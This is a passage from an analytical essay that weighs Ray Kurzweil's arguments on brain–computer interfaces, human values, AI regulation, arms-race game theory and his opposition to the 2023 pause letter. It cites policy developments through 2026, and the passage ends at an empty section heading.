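Fewer than 200 people have received a brain implant of this kind, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* article. One of them, Jasaun Knight, received his during brain cancer surgery, for a trial that lasted a few days. He moved a cursor and played games with his thoughts, and said it felt like having a superpower. The ability is impressive, though most people can already move a cursor by hand.

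Isaacs-Thomas (2026) reported in *ICYMI* in April that China had become the first country to approve an implant for general sale. The device is about the size of a coin and helps people with certain spinal injuries to grasp objects. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Elon Musk's company Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial, an advanced test of safety and effectiveness, in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that a little over thirty people have taken part in the company's work so far. The permission covers only research, so Neuralink still can't sell the implant.

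Kurzweil's merger would need much more than these implants, which mostly read signals about movement from a small area of the brain. An extension of the neocortex would have to exchange abstract thoughts with it in both directions. Stanford researchers have made mice see things that weren't there by writing patterns of activity into their brains. But the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, as cited in The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026), says that scientists understand the necessary circuits in only a few areas of the human brain, and that most advances are incremental.

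None of this refutes a forecast for the 2030s, and investment is growing quickly. Companies in the field raised more than $1 billion in the first part of 2026, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined. AI could also speed up the neuroscience. But going from 200 users to a billion by the end of 2038 would take a little over 22 doublings, or one about every six and a half months for twelve years. Software can spread that fast, but implants require surgeons and clinical trials.

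### Are our values good enough?

Both arguments are meant to show that AI will have *our* values, which is reassuring only if our values are fairly good. Kurzweil thinks our values are improving. He says that the advance of our ethical ideals has "profoundly reduced violence in recent centuries and decades", and that continuing this advance is the best way to avoid destructive conflict.

He has a point, because people in many countries are much less likely to be murdered than their ancestors were in the Middle Ages, and few governments now defend slavery or public torture. If AI learns from a civilisation that is becoming kinder, it has better examples to learn from than it would have had in 1400.

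But ideals probably weren't the only reason people became less violent. Police and courts could also punish them, and that works because no criminal is millions of times more intelligent than the police. An AI might learn our ideals from our books, but it wouldn't inherit our reasons to fear breaking the law, so Kurzweil's appeal to institutions can't simply carry over from people to superintelligence.

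A falling average can also hide a growing chance of one enormous disaster. Kurzweil treats the avoidance of nuclear war as an example of human wisdom. Yet in his 2005 book he mentions that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent. If that estimate was even roughly right, avoiding war also took luck. Political progress is not steady either. Honigmann notes in his 2024 review that democracy had been spreading over the long run that Kurzweil describes, but that this trend had reversed in the previous two years.

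### "But which of us?"

Hibbard, the Wisconsin scientist who thought designers could build an AI with no wish to escape, also criticized the merger argument in his 2005 review. He quoted Kurzweil's claim that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us" and asked, "But which of us?" He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later "if they allow it".

Hibbard pointed out that someone could say the same about nuclear weapons. "We" build and control them, so by Kurzweil's reasoning their use must reflect our values and they need no regulation. Nobody would accept this, because the person who can launch them is a particular person with his own interests. Hibbard added that Kurzweil surely didn't think an open market would have been better than the secretive government programmes that controlled these weapons. That same month, Kurzweil and Bill Joy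 had argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil didn't trust the open market with everything.

Hibbard's objection applies even if the merger goes perfectly. He feared that unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition until the intelligence gap between some humans and others was wider than the current gap between humans and their pets. The more intelligent humans would still have their competitive instincts, and they might show the others about as much respect as people show a pet. Kurzweil had opened his programme of defences in the 2005 book with a joke by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who said that people came from goldfish but didn't kill all the goldfish, and that perhaps the AIs would feed us once a week. If Hibbard is right, more intelligent humans could hold the position that Shostak gave to the AIs.

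Kurzweil can reply that information technology gets cheaper so quickly that the rich don't stay ahead for long. If an interface cost $1 million in 2032 and its price halved every sixteen months, it would cost about $5,500 ten years later. Mobile phones spread this way, and the argument is a serious answer to the worry that most people could never afford an interface.

But it doesn't address "if they allow it". The first people to own mobile phones gained no power to stop others from buying them. People who were far more intelligent than everyone else for ten years could use that lead to take control of the companies that made the interfaces, or of the governments that licensed them. They could then keep their lead by denying others the interfaces, however far prices fell.

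Kurzweil's remedy is for the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", so that what it does reflects everybody's values. This is the most sensible part of his case, because no small group could then impose its values on everyone else. But it is also a concession, since nobody would have to work at distributing AI if it were going to reflect humanity's values simply because it will be us.

Honigmann quotes the sentence with "equally" in place of "broadly", which would be a much more demanding goal, since a billion people could have some access to AI while a few companies owned nearly all of it. He finds the book's optimism unconvincing on this point and calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". He argues that every technology in the book will, in the short term, create losers faster than it improves life for society as a whole. The losers would need political power to get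 their share, and Kurzweil doesn't explain in the extract how they would gain that power.

Wide distribution also creates a risk, because it gives powerful AI to more people who would misuse it. Kurzweil knows of this risk. He told la Repubblica that he was worried about small, poorly controlled models, which are among the most widely distributed AI systems.

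## What does he say about regulation and arms races?

In the extract from the 2024 book, Kurzweil praises new laws and declarations about AI, but he doubts that governments can stop people from developing its most important abilities. He writes that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability. These views are compatible, because a government that can't prevent companies from building an AI that plans well can still make them test it, and can punish people who use it to commit crimes.

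His reason is that the idea behind general intelligence "is so broad". He doesn't elaborate, but he seems to mean that a ban would be hard to define. A treaty on chemical weapons can list the forbidden substances, but a law against AI that makes long-term plans would forbid software that schedules hospital operations along with software that plans invasions. A law narrow enough to allow the hospital software would probably also allow some of the software that plans invasions.

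A recent European ban shows how lawmakers can get around this. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal in the EU to sell an AI system that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, states that developers may still build the technical ability to generate images. Restricting sales works when the harm comes from customers, but not when it comes from a system still in development.

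Kurzweil mentions five measures with approval. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The EU then passed its AI Act, and the United Nations adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Kurzweil says that much depends on how governments implement these measures, that early regulation "will inevitably make mistakes", and that the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn. That is a sensible test, and there is now some evidence of how quickly they have learned.

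He credits part of the progress to the 2017 conference he attended at Asilomar. The organisers collected opinions on how people should manage AI and tried to distil them into principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). California's legislature has endorsed all 23 principles in a resolution, listed in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Kurzweil thinks that the companies' commitments and Biden's order "closely" reflect principle 7, on finding out why an AI caused harm, and principle 8, on explaining AI's part in court decisions. "Closely" overstates the match. The companies promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report what they can and can't do, but none of this ensures that anyone could explain a failure. The order asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in criminal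 justice, which falls well short of requiring an explanation that a judge could audit. Hibbard's more basic complaint, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, is that the principles are ambiguous, and that unless developers are open about their systems, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably.

### What he wanted from regulators in 2005

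The 2005 book proposes no rules specifically for AI. Kurzweil accepted safety regulation in general and regarded it as a narrow form of relinquishment, his word for deliberately giving up a technology. But he wrote mostly about its costs. He complained that new medical treatments waited five to ten years for approval in the United States, and that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease cost a million American lives. (This is too high. About 650,000 Americans died of heart disease in 2005, so even a perfect cure would have saved fewer.)

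Kurzweil also argued that regulation can slow defenders without slowing attackers. Bioterrorists ignore the Food and Drug Administration's rules, but scientists working on a vaccine have to follow them at every step. He contrasted medicine with software, where programmers had almost no regulation and little certification, and had kept computer viruses down to a nuisance while building an enormously productive industry.

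The argument works well for bioterrorism but doesn't carry over to misaligned AI, because it assumes that the danger comes from people who ignore the law. A well-known company that follows the law could also build a misaligned superintelligence, and a safety rule would then slow down the company creating the danger.

Later events have also weakened the software example, though Kurzweil did warn that the stakes would rise as people relied more on computers. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, forcing some of its services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports him as saying that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

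Kurzweil's attitude to the state in 2005 was mixed. He distrusted secretive government programmes to control AI, yet he wanted intelligence agencies to have the most powerful technologies available for finding terrorists, work he must have expected them to do in secret. The Cato Institute's reviewer contrasts his general outlook with Europe's more precautionary approach. That contrast fits the 2005 book better than the 2024 extract, in which he calls the EU AI Act a landmark.

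In both books, his favourite model of regulation is the set of guidelines that biologists agreed on in 1975 for research that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, later the site of the AI conference. In 2005 he wrote that scientists had strictly followed the guidelines and had reported no accidents in thirty years. He recommended the example for AI again in his TIME essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, published between the two books.

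It is a success, but the biologists were in a very different position from today's AI companies. Many worked at universities and depended on grants from the US government, which made following the guidelines a condition of funding. AI companies have their own money and expect to earn much more by being first.

### Should one side observe a ban that the other ignores?

Kurzweil praises two of the Asilomar principles for discouraging competition. Under Principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He expects countries to race anyway, because military powers will have strong reasons to want superintelligence first. It could be "a decisive advantage in warfare" and bring huge economic benefits.

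Kurzweil worries that racing developers will neglect alignment, but he omits the principle closest to that worry. Principle 18 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2017) covers only autonomous weapons. Principle 5, which would apply to Google, covers races between companies. Under it, teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

Kurzweil asks whether we would want our side to observe a ban on AI weapons if hostile forces did not. If an enemy sent an army of AI-controlled machines, he says, you would want smarter machines to defend you. He thinks this is the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, has made little progress. As of 2024, China was the only major military power to have endorsed the campaign, and it later clarified that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. According to the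 Cato Institute's reviewer, the book also notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken a separate pledge against developing them.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to observe a ban or build the weapons. The table ranks the results for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first.

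| | B observes the ban | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A observes the ban | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B observes the ban, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Either way, A does better by building, and B can reason the same way. They build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Kurzweil asks only about the right-hand column, where the enemy has already decided to build. His answer is correct there, and it is a fair objection to a pledge that one country takes alone. But supporters of a treaty want both sides to move from 2 to 3, not their own side to accept a 1. Whether that is possible depends on whether each side could tell if the other was cheating.

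Verification can change the result. Treat the numbers in the table as amounts, and suppose that A secretly breaks the ban. If B catches A in time, B builds too and A gets 2. If not, A gets 4. When the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth on average

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*,

which is less than the 3 that A gets by keeping its word whenever *p* is above one half. The inspectors don't have to be perfect. They only need to catch cheats more often than not, and early enough for the other side to respond.

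A treaty on superintelligence would need much better inspectors if Kurzweil is right that the technology could be decisive. If secretly building it first is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p*, and *p* has to exceed seven eighths before honesty is the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but the more a country could gain by winning, the harder it is to write a treaty that it would keep.

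Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect for a different reason. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that asks a human before it fires may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could convert one into the other with a software update. China prefers to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would be even harder to verify, because each side could build as many as it liked and nobody would learn whether the ban worked until a war began. Training a very large AI model takes data centres that are hard to hide, but inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing.

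The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope. Countries have avoided nuclear war and cut their arsenals. According to the Cato Institute's review, the number of active warheads fell 85 percent, from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. Some of the cuts were unilateral, but others came from treaties that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites despite deep distrust between the two countries.

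Verification would not persuade a country to sign a ban if it preferred an arms race. Kurzweil suspects that China supported a ban on autonomous weapons mainly because American ones could put it at a disadvantage. By the same logic, a country that expects to stay ahead may prefer a world in which everyone builds them to one in which no one does. Such a country isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. This preference may explain the refusals to sign at least as well as the fear that others would cheat.

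Kurzweil supplies the premise for another way out of the dilemma, though he doesn't draw the conclusion. If racing leads developers to neglect alignment, the winner may build something that it can't control. If that outcome is worth 0 to everybody and its chance is above one in four, building alone is worth less than 4 × ¾ = 3, so a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. The two sides would still need to reassure each other, because each would want to build if it thought the other was building, but neither would gain by cheating. Whether governments agree depends on how large they think the danger is, which is another reason to wish that Kurzweil had given a probability.

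### What became of the measures he cited

Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and about seven months after the 2024 book came out.

The companies' voluntary commitments didn't depend on a law that could be revoked, but the companies also faced no penalty for breaking them. The states now suing OpenAI have cited another of its promises, about computing power for safety research, so courts may yet give some weight to what companies pledge. The UN resolution has no legal force. Neither it nor the EU AI Act covers military AI, so two of the measures that encouraged Kurzweil don't address the arms race that worried him.

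The AI Act is the most substantial of the five. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. Kurzweil praised the act for "regulating high-risk systems", a category that includes software for screening job applicants, marking exams and assisting surgeons. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

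The EU says it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the delay inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards arrive.

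Other parts of the act are in force, including those most relevant to Kurzweil's subject. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had duties under it since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Extra rules on systemic risk apply to the largest models. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law also lets the EU's AI Office carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

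The evidence that Europe's policymakers learned quickly is mixed. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they became law the following July, six days before the old deadline, which is quick for the EU. The EU also added the ban on sexual images in response to software that had spread since the original act. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the deadline without fixing this.

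Someone who thinks the act demands too little could make a similar complaint. The EU found that it wasn't ready to apply the high-risk rules, and it can't learn whether they prevent harm until it does. The last of those rules will take effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed the act in April 2021. If computing keeps getting cheaper at Kurzweil's rate, a dollar will buy about 45 times as much computing at the end of that period as at the beginning.

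### From Bletchley to Manchester

The Bletchley summit was an achievement mainly because of who came. The United States and China both signed its declaration, although China stayed away on the second day, as Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports. The summit did not aim to set binding rules, but it also produced an agreement with several leading companies on testing models before release and an expert panel on the state of the science.

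The countries kept meeting, but their attention moved away from safety. The Bletchley meeting was called an "AI Safety Summit". France called its February 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. India named its meeting, planned for February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit". These names suggest what the hosts wanted to talk about, though they are weak evidence of what diplomats discuss.

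Safety returned to the agenda in November 2026, when Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham was responding partly to a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

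Kurzweil would presumably like most of this. But Burnham's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, and Kurzweil thinks the distinction between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on. In 2027 the distinction will still be clear enough to write into an agreement. If his forecasts are right, the signatories would have to revise the wording in the 2030s.

The compact's immediate problem is the United States. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He has also made beating China in AI a national priority. The American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. The G20 works by consensus, so it can't adopt the compact without Trump's agreement, and it would have no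 means of enforcing it.

The idea is also old for this field. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that the Indian prime minister asked the G20 for a very similar agreement in November 2025. If Burnham succeeds at the leaders' summit in November 2027, the G20 will sign an agreement two years after that request, which is longer than Burnham himself says the world can wait to act.

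### Does he misread politics?

Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the 2024 book for the Diplomatic Courier, thinks that Kurzweil understands technology but "certainly doesn't understand politics". He complains that Kurzweil assumes an easy fix for each danger. In Kurzweil's account, the market will punish technology companies that behave badly, and AI will design a vaccine if a state engineers a virus. Huminski's best point is that people adapted to earlier technologies because they had a generation or so to do it. If progress accelerates as much as Kurzweil predicts, the same amount of change will arrive in a few years, and political institutions will not speed up to match.

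This is a serious problem for Kurzweil, who says that everything depends on how fast policymakers learn. His law of accelerating returns covers computers, but he gives no comparable reason to expect parliaments to speed up. AI might help officials draft rules and check whether companies obey them, but it can't do much about how long 27 European governments take to agree, or about a government that doesn't want rules.

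Kurzweil's clearest political misjudgement concerns the executive order. He treated it as a sign of influence and progress in an extract published less than five months before a presidential election. Any president can cancel a predecessor's order, and Trump had already promised to cancel this one. Kurzweil did not mention in the extract that the American part of the progress he described depended on who won.

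Some of Huminski's criticism is unfair. Kurzweil relies even more on human institutions than on the market. He also warned that the value of the new measures would depend on how they were implemented, and the delays in Europe have proved him right. He judged politics better when he was pessimistic than when he was optimistic. He expected governments to race because they thought superintelligence would be decisive, and the American government now says openly that it intends to win.

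## Why did he oppose a pause in AI development?

Kurzweil gave four reasons for not signing the pause letter. He thought that its criterion was too vague, that developers who paused would fall behind those who didn't, that the benefits of AI were too great to delay, and that "more tailored" measures could make AI safe. The second reason is the strongest and has become stronger since 2023, while the other three are weaker than they look.

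*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

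The signatories quoted one of the Asilomar principles that Kurzweil had helped to create, but he opposed the pause. He wrote a two-paragraph reply in April, which Singularity Group, a company he co-founded, issued as a press release on 9 May. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) called the criterion "too vague to be practical". He also saw "a serious coordination problem", because those who agreed to pause "may fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree." He listed medicine, education and renewable energy among the fields that would benefit from AI. He said tailored measures could meet the signatories' safety concerns without holding up this research, but didn't name any. He mentioned the Asilomar conference as proof that he took safety seriously.

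In the extract from the 2024 book's chapter on peril, Kurzweil reviews the main AI policies of 2023 but does not mention the letter. He also doubts that anyone can usefully restrict fundamental AI capabilities, which is a more general form of the same objection.

### Relinquishment in the 2005 book

Most of Kurzweil's reply follows from what he wrote in 2005 about relinquishment, which he divided into three levels. Total relinquishment means renouncing all modern technology, as Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted people to do. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up one dangerous application and keeping the rest of the field. Kurzweil's example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

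Kurzweil accepted only fine-grained relinquishment, with exceptions for defensive nanobots and space probes. He thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole because the shrinking of every other technology led to it through hundreds of small, harmless steps. With some embarrassment, he quoted Kaczynski on how hard it is to separate the good parts of technology from the bad. He argued that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress on all these fronts, and that it would probably fail to remove the dangers. Research would go underground, where destructive uses would have the advantage because responsible scientists would lack the tools to develop defences.

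The argument about underground research makes sense for engineered viruses, which a few people might make in a small laboratory. It was much less convincing for AI in 2023, when training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money. The pause also would not have taken away the defenders' tools, because safety researchers would still have had GPT-4, which they had barely begun to understand. Researchers can only find faults in models that exist, so a very long halt might eventually leave them with little to learn, but a six-month pause would not.

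### Why did six months not qualify?

Kurzweil did accept some pauses. In the 2005 book he wrote that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might be needed from time to time, and gave the moratorium on gene splicing as his example. The biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg had suggested it, to last until scientists could deal with the safety concerns. By Kurzweil's account it lasted ten months, until the Asilomar guidelines of 1975.

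The pause letter's organisers appealed to the same precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the 1975 conference let scientists prohibit certain experiments and write rules for the others, and biotechnology then made huge progress. At its minimum length, the proposed AI pause would have been four months shorter than the biologists' moratorium. It was also fairly well targeted, since it would have affected only the few companies able to train such models and left existing products on sale. Kurzweil's complaint that the criterion was vague concerned the remaining condition, that a pause be "well-defined".

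He could have made a better case by comparing the purposes of the two pauses. The biologists feared specific dangers, such as someone putting the gene for a poison into a germ that spreads as easily as the common cold. They also had specific remedies, such as sealed laboratories and a ban on the riskiest experiments, and could agree on them within months. The AI labs would have had to write protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and nobody knew how to do that. The institute admitted that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." So in late September 2023, the labs would have had to choose between resuming without the protocols and extending the pause, perhaps indefinitely. An indefinite pause would have been much closer to the broad relinquishment Kurzweil had always rejected.

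Kurzweil had also long disliked moratoriums. His 2005 book mentions one by transplant surgeons, who had stopped putting animal organs into people for fear of spreading dormant viruses. He regretted that this could delay organs for millions of patients, and cited a proposal to replace the moratorium with guidelines and regulations. He showed the same preference in 2023 when he called for something "more tailored."

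### Was "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague?

As a legal rule, "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, because nobody had defined "powerful" and a model can be better than GPT-4 at chemistry and worse at poetry. But the institute had already suggested a remedy on 31 March, before Kurzweil replied. It said most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could cover training runs above some threshold.

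The institute didn't propose a number, but the EU and the United States soon did. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). President Biden's executive order, signed seven months after the letter appeared, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵.

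| | Training operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | half |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | the same |
| US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | five times |

A pause could have used either threshold, or one in between. Kurzweil was right about the wording, but that was a reason to ask for a better definition rather than to oppose the pause. A limit on computation also avoids his later objection that general intelligence is too broad an idea to restrict, because regulators could count operations instead of defining intelligence.

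The weakness of such a limit is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. For many language models, the training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable connections in the network) used for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model, released in December 2024. That gives

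6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, and neither threshold would have covered it.

But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the computation needed for a given ability fell at a steady rate over that time, it would have fallen by about 40 percent in six months. A fixed threshold would then have worked tolerably well for the pause the signatories proposed, though regulators would have had to lower it repeatedly during a pause of several years.

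### Would those who paused have fallen behind?

Kurzweil's warning about falling behind applies to a pause that only some developers join. The signatories had asked for a pause that included everyone, with governments stepping in if necessary. To answer them, he needed to show that nobody could arrange such a pause, but he only asserted that it would be difficult.

As Kurzweil had expected, no major lab announced a pause in response to the letter. That September, the letter's organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he hadn't expected the letter to stop them. Tegmark and Kurzweil both saw competition as the obstacle to a pause, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. The institute believed that the labs would like to pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure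 they felt from competitors.

"Far behind" was probably an exaggeration in 2023. A six-month pause would set a company back about six months, which the institute argued was too short for other countries to catch up. OpenAI might have kept its lead even if it had paused alone. Google didn't announce a model it considered better than GPT-4 until December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause that spring might not have delayed the company much.

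The leads are smaller now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies all stopped for six months and China didn't, they could lose half or all of their lead.

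A pause that included China would avoid this, but each side would want proof that the other had stopped. Such proof was more feasible in 2023 than Kurzweil implied. A common AI chip at the time could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so training a model as large as GPT-4 would have taken 25,000 of them three months. The chips alone would have used about as much electricity as 8,000 American homes. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made nearly all of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could have tracked where large numbers of them went and looked for data centres big enough to train such a model.

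But better methods make cheating easier to hide. Training a model with only as much computation as DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about 4,000 of the same chips three months. A developer could also spread the work over several sites, or claim that the chips were answering customers' questions. Negotiating inspections, installing monitoring equipment and training inspectors would also have taken much longer than six months. Verification is therefore a good answer to Kurzweil if the goal is a slowdown of several years, but it could not have made the pause proposed in 2023 workable.

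Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox introduce the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make such a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team behind the scenario, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, still expects extraordinarily fast economic growth before then. If that is right, people could have many of the benefits Kurzweil wants without developing AI as fast as possible. However, the scenario shows only what a deal might look like and gives little evidence that governments would sign one.

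### What would six months have cost?

Kurzweil's concern that a pause would hold back AI's benefits is serious, because he expects AI to save an enormous number of lives. In 2005 he rejected the rule that people should avoid any action with even a small risk of disaster. He preferred the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which weighs the risks of acting against the risks of not acting. He didn't weigh these risks in his reply to the letter, but his own figures allow a rough comparison.

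Suppose that a pause delays some medical advance by *t* years, that the advance would prevent *D* deaths a year, and that *N* people are alive. The pause then costs *D* × *t* lives. If it lowers the chance of human extinction by Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × *N* lives on average. The two are equal when

Δ*p* = *D* × *t* / *N*.

In 2005, Kurzweil put the toll of delaying treatments for heart disease at a million American lives a year. That figure is too high, but using it favours his side. A half-year delay would then mean 500,000 deaths. With 8.2 billion people in the world, lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation.

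The other rows of the table use approximate numbers of deaths worldwide and are more generous still.

| What arrives six months late | Deaths it would prevent each year | Lives lost to the delay | Fall in extinction risk that would offset them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for heart disease in the US (Kurzweil's figure) | 1 million | 500,000 | 0.006 points |
| A cure for heart and circulatory disease worldwide | 20 million | 10 million | 0.12 points |
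| An end to all deaths | 62 million | 31 million | 0.38 points |

All three rows assume that the advance works perfectly, reaches every patient at once, and arrives a full six months late because of the pause. They include only people now alive and weight each death equally, regardless of age. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse and the required fall in risk far smaller, but the required fall would be larger if the rows also included other benefits of AI, such as cheaper energy.

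The last row is less absurd for Kurzweil than it would be for most people. He told la Repubblica that soon after AGI arrives, diligent people would probably reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to their life expectancy for every year they live. Somebody who died just before then might lose centuries of life. The same is true of people killed in a catastrophe at that time, so this hardly changes the comparison.

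A real six-month pause would probably have sacrificed much less than the table suggests. In the same interview Kurzweil praised AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins when scientists had worked out only about 190,000. AlphaFold is a specialised program and far smaller than GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected it. Kurzweil also returned to his drone example, asking whether people should stop using drones to deliver medicine. But the signatories wanted companies to keep the AI they had and only wait before building something more powerful.

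Kurzweil could reply that AGI will bring the greatest medical gains, and that the pause would have delayed AGI. The pause might have done so, but probably by less than six months, because the labs could have gone on testing ideas and buying chips. By Kurzweil's estimate of how fast computing gets cheaper, a dollar would have bought about 30 percent more computing by the end of the pause, so the next models could have been larger. A shorter delay would mean fewer deaths, but also a smaller safety benefit, because part of the progress would have come in a jump when the pause ended.

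The value of the pause depends mostly on whether it would have made AI safer. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent, a pause would have had to remove only about an eight-hundredth of that danger to be justified in the first row of the table, but about a thirteenth in the last. A pause that only careful companies observed might have removed none of the danger, or even increased it by giving careless companies the lead, and patients would still have waited longer. Kurzweil's argument about benefits is therefore not strong enough without the coordination problem.

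### What were the "more tailored" measures?

The signatories asked for some tailored measures of their own, including new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic, audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Kurzweil didn't mention these in his reply, though he could have endorsed any of them while rejecting the pause.

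Kurzweil and the signatories disagreed mainly about timing. The signatories wanted safeguards in place before the next generation of models, while Kurzweil was content for both to develop at the same time. His approach prevailed by default, as companies trained several more generations while governments were still writing the rules. Biden's executive order was later revoked, and safeguards have not kept pace as Kurzweil hoped.

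### The slowdowns of 2025 and 2026

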